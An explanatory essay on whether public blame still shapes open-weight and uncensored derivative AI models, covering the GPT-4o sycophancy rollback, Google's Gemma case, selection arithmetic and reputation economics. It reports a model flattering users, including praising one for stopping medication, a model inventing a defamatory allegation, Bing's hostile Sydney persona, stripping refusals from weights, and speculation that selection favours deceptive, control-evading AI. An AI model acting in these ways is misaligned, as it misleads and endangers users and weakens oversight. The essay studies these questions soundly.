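# Open-weight and derivative AI models beyond the reach of reputational pressure

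## Open-weight models and how a scandal changes a hosted product

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). When a hosted model misbehaves in public, its provider can change it for every user at once, and public blame gives the provider a reason to do so. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can change every copy. It is an open question how far blame still shapes the behaviour of such models and of the altered versions other people make from them.

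### Weights, derivatives and hubs

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Developers first set them through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing and picks up most of its knowledge. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the model on examples of ideal answers, and after that uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a bomb. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can change it.

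Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for instance to improve its Portuguese or make its prose more ornate. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. A model made in either way is called a derivative. An uncensored derivative is one that someone has deliberately altered so that it rarely refuses requests, either by further training or by editing the weights directly.

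Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the loss of accuracy is usually small enough for practical use. People tend to compress a model before reposting it, and the reposted copy is called a redistribution.

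Most of this traffic passes through model hubs, websites that store and distribute models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, and drew family trees linking each model to those it was made from. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen of them were made directly from IBM's release, including thirteen compressed versions, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own.

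Once someone has downloaded a model, they can run it on their own machine, with no internet connection and nobody monitoring its use. Companies that publish weights accept this for the benefits of openness. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list independent auditing, privacy, cheaper research and adaptation to neglected languages among those benefits. They also point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training data and pipeline private.

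### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week. OpenAI had wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

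The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead based on the positive results.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (flatters too much) and promised a fix. Users were posting screenshots, and Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. On Sunday Altman called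 the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", a remark also reported in CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first, and Altman announced on Tuesday that paid users would follow, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported.

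It is unclear how much embarrassment contributed to the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called it "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI attributes the decision to early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and mentions neither the press nor lost customers. The loss of goodwill is therefore well documented, but we can only guess whether OpenAI lost revenue. The timing is consistent with a response to public pressure, though OpenAI might have acted on its internal signals a little later anyway.

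Trial users approved of the update, at least by the measures OpenAI was using, and it took a public row to reveal what was wrong with it. Public blame and user preference can therefore favour different changes to a model, and of the two, only preference still influences a model that blame does not reach.

### Five links

Five things happened in sequence, and each depended on the one before.

1. Someone saw the behaviour. Flattery is easy to recognise and easy to screenshot.
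2. Observers traced it to a named maker. Everyone knew whose product ChatGPT was.
3. The maker lost something. For OpenAI this was goodwill; in other cases it might be customers, partners, staff, investors or political favour. Such a loss, or the prospect of it, is what reputational pressure consists of.
4. The maker changed the model.
5. The change reached every user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, all starting from the same default.

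This chain of events is scandal-driven selection, in which public blame makes a behaviour rarer among the models in use. Selection was nearly total for GPT-4o because one provider controlled every copy. It also extended to later models to some extent, since OpenAI promised to test them for sycophancy before release and to treat such faults as grounds for holding a launch back.

This was an easy case because ordinary users could see the fault and OpenAI had the previous version ready to restore. A subtler fault, or one with no clean version to go back to, would presumably take longer to fix. Central control was also how the fault had reached every user in about two days. Someone running a downloaded model keeps the version they have, whether the next one is better or worse.

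### The same links for an altered copy

Suppose a company publishes a model, a pseudonymous user alters it so that it stops refusing requests, and several other people compress and repost the result. This is common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security research firm 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face alone.

A model's behaviour is harder to observe when people run it locally, because the company that trained the original cannot see what they do with their copies. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that evidence on how people use altered models is mostly anecdotal for this reason. Any researcher can download the model and test it, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with the weights of GPT-4o, but there is no mass of ordinary users running into the same fault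 in the same week. Users of an uncensored derivative may also find nothing surprising to report, because its maker advertises that it will answer anything.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. The original company, the person who altered the model, the person who compressed it and the developer who built an app on it can each blame another. Model family trees help only as far as uploaders document their work. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models on Hugging Face had no model card (the page that describes a model), and that a derived model's card tended to be shorter than its parent's.

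Whether the maker then loses anything depends on what the maker had to lose. A hobbyist who gives a model away under a pseudonym has no customers or share price to protect, and may take condemnation from AI companies or politicians as a compliment. One developer of software for making uncensored derivatives told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that criminal use follows from AI models being tools. He objected to a small set of companies deciding what is acceptable, and was preparing to keep his software available even if hubs began to remove the models people made with it. He is only one developer, speaking about a project he believes in, and others might quietly give up after brief criticism. Still, his case shows that the third link can fail completely, since he treated blame as a reason to continue.

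A maker who wanted to change the model could upload a corrected version or delete the old one, so the fourth link still exists in principle, but it is voluntary.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems, lists what a host can do after release: monitor and limit use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Redistribution further weakens control, because the people who repost models are mostly not the people who alter them. 10a Labs found that only 24% of those who produced uncensored models also redistributed any, and concluded that a model's availability no longer depends on its first producer. Its example is a large redistributing account that disappeared from Hugging Face after the data was collected.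 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but gives no count.

### Three cases that people run together

"Open-weight model" covers at least three situations, and arguments about reputation go wrong when they slide between them. The first is an official release, published by a known company that trained the model. In the second, somebody publishes a derivative under a pseudonym that they keep for years and that other users recognise. The third is an anonymous copy, reposted from an account that nobody follows and that may not last. Reasoning from the mechanism alone, the links should fare like this:

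| Link | Official release | Derivative under a stable pseudonym | Anonymous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the behaviour | Holds, mostly | Weakens | Weakens |
| Observers trace it to a maker | Holds | Weakens: they find a name, perhaps no person | Breaks |
| The maker loses something | Holds | Weakens: followers, donations or a hub account are at stake | Breaks |
| The maker changes the model | Holds for hosted access and later versions | Weakens: only if the maker cares to | Breaks: the poster can only delete |
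| The change reaches every user | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

Real cases fit the first column fairly well. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma, its family of open-weight models, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, saying that it had never meant the model for consumers or for factual questions. It kept Gemma available through its API, according to *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), a news report reproduced by Blackburn's office.

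So far the sequence resembles the GPT-4o affair. But the senator complained in a second letter, which her office summarised in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. She put Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million. Her figures deserve some caution because she is a party to the dispute, but the removal left existing copies in place, whatever their number. She also reported that Gemini, Google's hosted flagship, did not invent the allegation when asked the same question. One prompt proves little, but the result is what one would expect if a company takes more care over the product its reputation depends on.

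An earlier case shows the fifth link on its own. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. The team apologised in a post that Android Authority reproduced. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and put it back online. No scandal had forced the deletion, so the episode is not evidence about links one to three. It does show that a large company failed to withdraw a model despite moving about as fast as anyone could.

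OpenAI can fix a hosted model overnight, but it cannot fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, even though its reputation is at stake in both cases. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and could not have recalled. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. On release, OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

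### The claim in two strengths

The strong form of the claim is that reputational pressure works only on branded, hosted products. On this view, the makers and distributors of other models lose nothing when people condemn what those models do, so scandal has no effect on which behaviours persist in them. The weak form is that pressure works on these models too, but less well and indirectly. It may act on a company's next official release, on businesses that build branded apps from open weights, or on model hubs, which have reputations of their own.

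The strong form of the claim is that reputational pressure doesn't work on open-weight models. Gemma is evidence against this if "work" means that the maker responds, because Google did. It is much weaker evidence if "work" means that the behaviour becomes rarer among all the models in use, since the downloaded copies went on as before. Which behaviours persist depends on this second effect, which is far harder to observe because nobody can count what runs on private machines.

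The best general argument for the weak form is that removing a model from a hub makes it harder to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, accepts that no one can withdraw every copy of a published model and that a determined person will find one. But it adds that removal from a hub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. If most people take whatever is easiest to find, pressure on a few large hubs could change what most of them run, even if every deleted file still circulates somewhere. This argument does not hold if the users who matter are the determined ones.

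## What selection predicts when part of the population is out of reach

A scandal's effect on the models in use depends on how much of that use it reaches and on what happens in the rest. Biologists have a short formula for calculating this kind of effect. It shows what would follow if blame didn't reach open-weight models and which quantities someone would have to measure to find out whether it does, but it can't settle that question by itself.

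### Variation, copying and unequal spread

Selection takes place in any population where members differ, new members resemble the ones they derive from, and some variants spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that they do not depend on biology. He gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft now builds its successor on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as the degree to which it propagates, so a model that spreads widely is fit whether or not it benefits its users.

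Open-weight models vary because many people fine-tune and merge them. Laufer and colleagues provide evidence that traits also pass from parent models to their derivatives. They compared the metadata of related models (labels such as licence, language and task) and found that models from the same family resemble each other more than models paired at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. So derivatives change quickly and tend to change in the same direction, as we would expect if their makers were responding to similar demands.

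One of these shared changes was a drift from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, sometimes against the original model's terms. A company's conditions seem to have less effect as successive developers adapt its model. But Laufer and colleagues measured licence labels, which don't show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

Unequal spread is harder to measure because the result depends on whether one counts files, users or hours of use. Suppose a hub holds one official release and nine uncensored derivatives. The official release has 9,000 users who each spend an hour a week with it, and the derivatives have 1,000 users in total who each spend ten hours. The derivatives then make up 90% of the files, 10% of the users and about 53% of the hours. If the hub deletes eight of the derivatives and their users all switch to the ninth, the derivatives' share of files drops to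 50% but their shares of users and hours stay the same, so a count of files alone would wrongly suggest that the deletion had reduced their use.

The right unit depends on the concern. Hours of use are a reasonable measure of which behaviours people encounter. For rare and very harmful misuse, the number of capable people with access probably matters more, and a single user might be enough to cause the harm. The example below uses shares of hours of use, although researchers mostly have to rely on download counts.

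### The update rule

Let p be the share of use that shows some behaviour, and let s be the behaviour's advantage per round. In each round, use that shows the behaviour grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to use that doesn't. The first kind then amounts to p(1 + s) and the second to 1 − p, which add up to 1 + sp. Dividing the first by the total gives the new share:

p' = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

The value of s is negative where scandals drive users away or lead the provider to change the model, and positive where users prefer models that show the behaviour and nobody stops them. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was close to the extreme case, s = −1, in which the behaviour disappears in a single round.

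The rule is easier to follow using odds, the ratio of use with the behaviour to use without it. Each round multiplies the odds by 1 + s, so they halve when s = −0.5.

The change in one round is p' − p = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp). The term p(1 − p) measures variety and is zero when all use shows the behaviour or none does. Blame cannot shift people towards a better-behaved model if none exists. Hendrycks makes the same point more generally, using the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the speed of adaptation is proportional to the variation available.

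### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Pressure can reach 90% of use but not the other 10%. The behaviour starts at 20% in both parts, with an advantage of −0.5 in the reachable part and +0.2 in the unreachable part.

| Round | Reachable part | Unreached part | All use | Proportion of the behaviour that is unreached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
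| 1 | 11.1% | 23.1% | 12.3% | 19% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 26.5% | 7.9% | 33% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 30.2% | 5.7% | 53% |

After three rounds the behaviour is much rarer overall, and more than half of what remains is in the tenth of the population that selection doesn't reach. A researcher who tested only hosted models would see it fall from 20% to 3% and would somewhat overstate the improvement.

If the rounds continue, the overall share falls to a low of about 4.5% in round five. It then climbs, because the behaviour has almost disappeared from the reachable part but is still spreading in the unreached part. In the long run the share approaches 10%, the size of the unreached part, which is the ceiling as long as nobody moves between the two parts. If only 1% of use were out of reach, the behaviour could take over there completely and still account for only 1% of all use.

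However, people do move between the two parts of the population. Displacement occurs when pressure drives a behaviour out of one part and into another where the pressure doesn't work. Suppose that after round three, people who want the behaviour and can no longer easily get it from reachable models move to the unreached part, taking 5 points of use with them. The reachable part now makes up 85% of use, still with a 3% rate, and contributes 2.6 points. The unreached part contributes its earlier 3 points and the 5 new ones. The total is about 10.6%, and three quarters of it comes from the unreached part. If the same people had left at the start, the total after three rounds would have been 10.9%.

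If a twentieth of all use moves out of reach, the behaviour is nearly twice as common as it would be without displacement, but still only about half as common as before the scandal. To bring it back to 20%, almost 15 of the 18 percentage points of use that originally showed the behaviour in the reachable part would have to move. Displacement on that scale seems plausible only for something people want badly and can easily get elsewhere. Someone who mildly enjoyed a flattering chatbot will probably not install a model at home to get the flattery back.

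The example keeps s constant, although public attention fades. It introduces no new models, and it weights every hour of use equally, whether someone asks for a crude poem or for help with a weapon. It also treats the two parts as separate, although derivatives start from official releases. When a company changes its next release, it changes what derivative makers start from, and some of them will keep the change while others undo it. A round also has no fixed length, so the example can't be used to predict how many months anything will take.

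### Evolutionary arguments about AI

Hendrycks uses the selection view to predict that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. In his view, careful developers don't solve the problem, because others can build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs.

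That last step also applies to open-weight models, without any assumption about what future agents will be like. When a company trains its model to refuse a request, users who want an answer can switch to an uncensored derivative. The rest of the argument is much more speculative. It concerns autonomous systems that increasingly run things themselves, whereas today's derivatives are files that people choose to download.

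Hendrycks also observes that a system can spread merely by appearing useful. People reward models for telling them what they already believe, which encourages the kind of sycophancy GPT-4o showed. Ordinary approval can therefore produce a positive selection coefficient s.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep large social systems working in their interest. Explicit control includes voting, boycotts and strikes, while implicit control comes from economies and states needing human labour. They argue that both will weaken as AI replaces that labour. Consumers with less money, for instance, have less to withhold. Reputational pressure on an AI company is a form of explicit control, and makers who give their derivatives away are already beyond the reach of a boycott, well before any of the economic changes that Kulveit and colleagues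 foresee.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture includes a case that closely resembles the two-part population. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually modify their customer-facing models to keep the persona from emerging, but that a few lines of prompting easily bring it out in other models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

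In this case, the coverage itself helped to copy the behaviour, an effect that the update rule has no term for. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, and a model that can play Sydney on request does not necessarily behave like Sydney by default.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes their wider forecast, pointing out that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The arithmetic above doesn't need that assumption, because people would still choose among existing models if all development stopped tomorrow.

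### What difference deliberate choice makes

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks draws conclusions about blind natural selection from Lewontin's three conditions, which breeding also meets. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. The outcome depends on who does the selecting and what they want. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich regard these systems as domesticated. By domesticated they do not mean safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs.

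They add that fierce competition can make a technology safer, as it did in aviation, where passengers care about safety and airlines compete on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline and led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

Reputational pressure is most effective in a case like air travel, where everyone hears about a crash, the airline is known, and passengers can book with someone else. According to Boudry and Friederich, the optimistic conclusion depends on strict regulation, liability law, and customers who want safety. Uncensored derivatives given away under a pseudonym largely lack such customers. A pseudonym that lasts for years may still give its owner something to lose, a question economists have studied in anonymous markets.

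Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here, because competition determines most of what developers select for. If one developer selects against selfish traits, others can still build the more competitive version, and after release it is often too late to select at all.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, take a middle position in a 2026 paper. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objection that he and Friederich assume central control. They write that when weights are open, models are easy to copy and modify, and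 many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions succeed.

Boudry replies that selection by many different breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different tastes shaped medieval crops without a central programme. He argues that such variety, if anything, makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over.

This argument seems a strong answer to the fear that AI will evolve its own drive to survive, but a much weaker one to the claim that condemned behaviours persist out of reach. The +0.2 in the worked example could come entirely from deliberate human choices, and Boudry accepts that some people will select models for attacks or for holding users' attention. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. Scandal-driven selection works on its own only if the people choosing the models share the public's disapproval, and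 many of those choosing models in the unreached population don't.

The objection does narrow the prediction. Someone running Google's Gemma at home doesn't want an invented news article any more than Senator Blackburn did. For faults of that kind, s may be negative even without a scandal, because users switch to a more accurate model once they notice. Refusals are different, because people choose uncensored models for the same lack of refusals that the public condemns. The behaviours to expect in the unreached population are therefore those on which its users and the public disagree. Flattery is somewhere in between, because people reward it without necessarily looking for it and may not notice it as a fault.

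Müller and his co-authors also warn that partial control of evolving AI can backfire. Boudry quotes their comparison with antibiotics, whose widespread use promotes resistant bacteria. Incomplete control would likewise favour AI that can get around it. Boudry agrees with them about systems that copy themselves, and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a catastrophe.

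A similar effect could occur among the people who distribute models. If hubs delete the accounts that are easiest to find, distributors who keep copies in several places will make up a larger share of those that remain. This would change who supplies the models, whereas displacement moves users, and both could happen together. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors propose absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems as the remedy, but a company gives up that control when it publishes weights.

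### Whom activists blame

The worked example also assumes that blame works evenly across the reachable part of the population, but research on the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s suggests that it doesn't. Economic Sociology's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014) describes a study by the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child of how those campaigns affected American companies' sales, share prices, general reputation and specialised ratings between 1993 and 2000. They used fixed-effects regressions, which compare each company with itself over time so that lasting differences between companies don't distort the result, and event studies, which look for unusual share-price movements around particular events.

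The campaigns did damage only in some circumstances. Sales fell for specialised clothing and footwear brands, and major events depressed share prices at least for a while, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Corporate Giants Easy Target for Activists*. Bartley concluded that some campaigns have an effect and others don't. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016), which also draws on campaigns from the 1990s, likewise describes movements' influence on companies as dependent on context. A constant −0.5 per round therefore overstates the effect of scandal, even for companies with reputations to protect.

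In a second study, Bartley and Child asked which companies become targets. Activists tended to choose companies that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations. Companies with all three characteristics were "nearly guaranteed to be a target", Bartley said in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). Nearly all major clothing brands had their goods made in poorly supervised factories abroad, as The Society Pages notes, but Nike's logo became the symbol of the problem. Activists chose Nike strategically, since a famous brand depends on its public image and a large buyer has influence over its suppliers. *What Makes Firms Targets of Internet/Media Criticism?* suggests that seeking attention may even lead activists to target companies with good records on social responsibility.

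Conduct may also have played a part. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that bad conditions existed throughout the industry, but he suspected that companies built around a brand squeezed their suppliers harder than others did. If he is right, the campaigns partly targeted the worst offenders, not only the best-known companies. His suspicion would be hard to test because the companies that nobody campaigned against also attracted less scrutiny.

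For AI, these findings imply that a behaviour common to many models will cause trouble mainly for the few well-known companies. An obscure developer with a registered office and paying customers may still escape blame for something that would embarrass Google. The reachable part of the population is then smaller than the set of identifiable makers, and the 90% in the example is probably too high for behaviours that are widespread and not very newsworthy.

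Activists could pressure unbranded clothing factories through the brands that bought from them. Nike could demand better conditions and take its orders elsewhere if a factory refused. With open-weight models, the famous company is usually the supplier and the pseudonymous modifier is its customer. Google can't apply the same pressure to someone who has already downloaded Gemma, because it buys nothing from them. The nearest counterpart to Nike is a company that builds a branded app on somebody else's derivative, because it has customers to lose and can choose a different model. When a person downloads the same derivative for private use, activists have no brand to pressure.

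## How anonymous sellers earn a reputation, and what follows for free models

Economists have worked out when a long-held pseudonym keeps a seller honest, and researchers have measured its value on eBay and on darknet markets, hidden websites where anonymous vendors sell illegal drugs. Reputation in these markets mostly gets sellers to treat their customers well, but the main worry about uncensored models is harm to people other than their users.

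### When honesty pays

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what makes a firm keep its promises when no court will enforce them. They focused on qualities that buyers can't check before paying, such as the taste of a hamburger. In their model, every customer hears about any cheating and stops buying from the cheat. Firms still cheat if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because they have no future profits to lose. A firm stays honest only if its price is above cost and cheating would end those profits.

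Let π be the extra profit per period that a good name brings. Let g be the one-off gain from cheating, on top of that period's usual profit. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. Next period's premium is then worth πd today, the following one πd², and so on, which adds up to πd/(1 − d). Honesty pays if

πd / (1 − d) ≥ g

Suppose a vendor's good name brings in an extra $10 a week, and passing off cheap stock as the real thing would bring in a one-time extra $60. If d = 0.9, the future premiums are worth $90 and the vendor stays honest, but if d = 0.8, they are worth only $40 and the vendor cheats. The break-even value of d is about 0.86.

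Even a patient seller can have a low d if the business might soon end. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) multiplies the ordinary discount factor by the chance that the person will still be active next period. If our vendor values next week's dollar at 99 cents but sees a 15% chance each week that the police will shut down the market, d is about 0.84. The premiums are then worth about $53, which is less than the vendor would gain by cheating.

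Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reached the same condition by analyzing prices. If r is the interest rate per period, then d = 1/(1 + r) and the inequality reduces to π ≥ rg. In his model, g is the money a firm saves by making the lowest-quality product that sellers are allowed to sell. At 5% interest and a saving of $60, a premium of $3 per sale is enough.

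That assumes buyers notice poor quality by the next period. Shapiro also considered attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features. If buyers fail to observe the true quality with probability γ, the necessary premium rises to rg/(1 − γ). When they miss it nine times out of ten, the $3 premium becomes $30, and as γ approaches 1 the premium grows without limit. The premium also grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods before buyers find out. Reputation therefore works well only for enforcing qualities that customers notice soon.

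### Cheap names, sold names and shared names

Klein and Leffler also assumed that customers know which firm they are buying from and that a firm that cheats can't return to the same industry under a new name, though an online seller may need only a minute to create one.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an internet support group. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups with new stories. In the paper's model, players meet at random and each chooses whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one does, that player loses 1 point and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get nothing. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them.

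Everyone can cooperate when names are permanent, as long as they punish anybody who broke the rules in the previous round and no more than half the players leave each round. This stops working when players can change names freely, because an exploiter can come back looking like an innocent newcomer. A lot of cooperation is still possible if established players treat all newcomers badly for a while, even honest ones, so that a new name is worth less than an old one in good standing. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does much better once there are a few malicious players or occasional honest mistakes.

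*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005), a set of lecture notes, gives a formula for how large this cost has to be. A seller can cheat, drop the name and return next period under a new one. If establishing the new name costs A, honesty is the better choice when A exceeds g/d, which is about $67 for the vendor with d = 0.9. The cost could be advertising or a period of low prices.

What it takes to build a reputation also limits how much blame can hurt someone who uses a pseudonym. However angry people are about what the owner did, the owner of a ruined pseudonym loses no more than it would take to build up an equally good one.

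Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to make names more durable. One is to charge entry fees, which allow others to trust newcomers but keep out people who gain little from taking part. The other is to issue certificates that give each person a single pseudonym per community, which they can't replace and which isn't linked to their real identity. A model hub that used such certificates could permanently expel someone without learning who they were.

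A durable name can also change hands. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market where customers cannot see that a firm has a new owner. Firms then buy and sell names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good ones. In a later model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. Being able to sell a name could therefore give an owner who is about to quit a reason to keep behaving well. But Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. If the owner of a well-known account on a model hub loses interest and passes on the password, followers cannot see the change, and the new owner inherits years of trust.

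When buyers can't see much of an individual's record, they judge that person by the group. Tirole's main example is corruption. Suppose a temporary temptation leads many officials to take bribes. Those who did now have less to gain from honesty, so they keep taking them. New officials arrive with clean records, but people suspect them too, because they can't reliably tell them apart from the old ones. Since honesty brings the newcomers little, they also become corrupt, and corruption continues after the original officials have left. A short crackdown doesn't reverse this, because trust returns only after enough clean periods in a row. Tirole presents this asymmetry between a brief temptation and a brief crackdown as an example, not a general result.

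A model redistributed by an unknown account is in much the same position as a new official. Users can't judge the account itself, so they have to go by other uploads of the same kind. When someone posts a defective copy, most of the damage to reputation therefore falls on other uploaders, as Klein and Leffler observe of sellers whom buyers can't identify. Firms deal with this problem by dismissing workers who harm the firm's reputation. A hub can delete an account, but its owner can open another as long as new accounts are easy to create.

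### What buyers pay for a good name

The cleanest test of the theory is an experiment reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006). John Swanson, an established eBay dealer, sold matched pairs of lots of old postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own highly rated identity and the other under a new identity that he also ran. Shipping, billing and payment were the same. Buyers were willing to pay more when they saw the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

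On a $15 item, that comes to about $1.20. A seller who takes the money and sends nothing gains $15 at most, so the premium on about a dozen future sales would be enough to make honesty more profitable. This holds only if cheating once destroys the whole premium, and the researchers' second experiment gives some reason to doubt that. They compared fairly new sellers with and without negative feedback and found that one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

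They were surprised by this, but it fits the account of easily replaced pseudonyms quite well. If any newcomer might be a former cheat, buyers already distrust newcomers and learn little more from a bad rating or two. Another, more mundane explanation is that eBay's listings at the time showed only a seller's net score, and a buyer had to click on it to see how many ratings were negative.

Earlier studies had compared existing sellers, with mixed results. Resnick and colleagues list fifteen. Most found some benefit from positive feedback, but three found none. One study of golf clubs found that sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned a premium of about $46, over 10% of the average price. Another, on collectible coins, found that a third negative rating reduced the price by 11%. Such comparisons may overstate the value of ratings, because experienced sellers also tend to have better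 photographs, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Randomising the seller's identity removes that problem, although the randomised results come from one dealer and one kind of product.

On a darknet market, buyers are anonymous too, and they can't take a dishonest vendor to court. *Reputation in the Internet black market* (2015) describes how buyers rate vendors from 0 to 5 stars with a short note and post longer reviews on forums. Some vendors give away free samples to attract good reviews, which is one way to pay the entry cost in Cabral's formula.

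Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, analysed transactions on one such market. According to a summary by NSCR, the Netherlands Institute for the Study of Crime and Law Enforcement, sellers with better ratings from buyers asked higher prices and sold their goods faster. The researchers did not assign ratings at random, so better drugs may account for part of the difference. Still, Przepiorka and colleagues conclude that a market can develop social order even when no institutions or social ties hold its members together. The evidence is good for the narrow claim that a pseudonym can be worth protecting.

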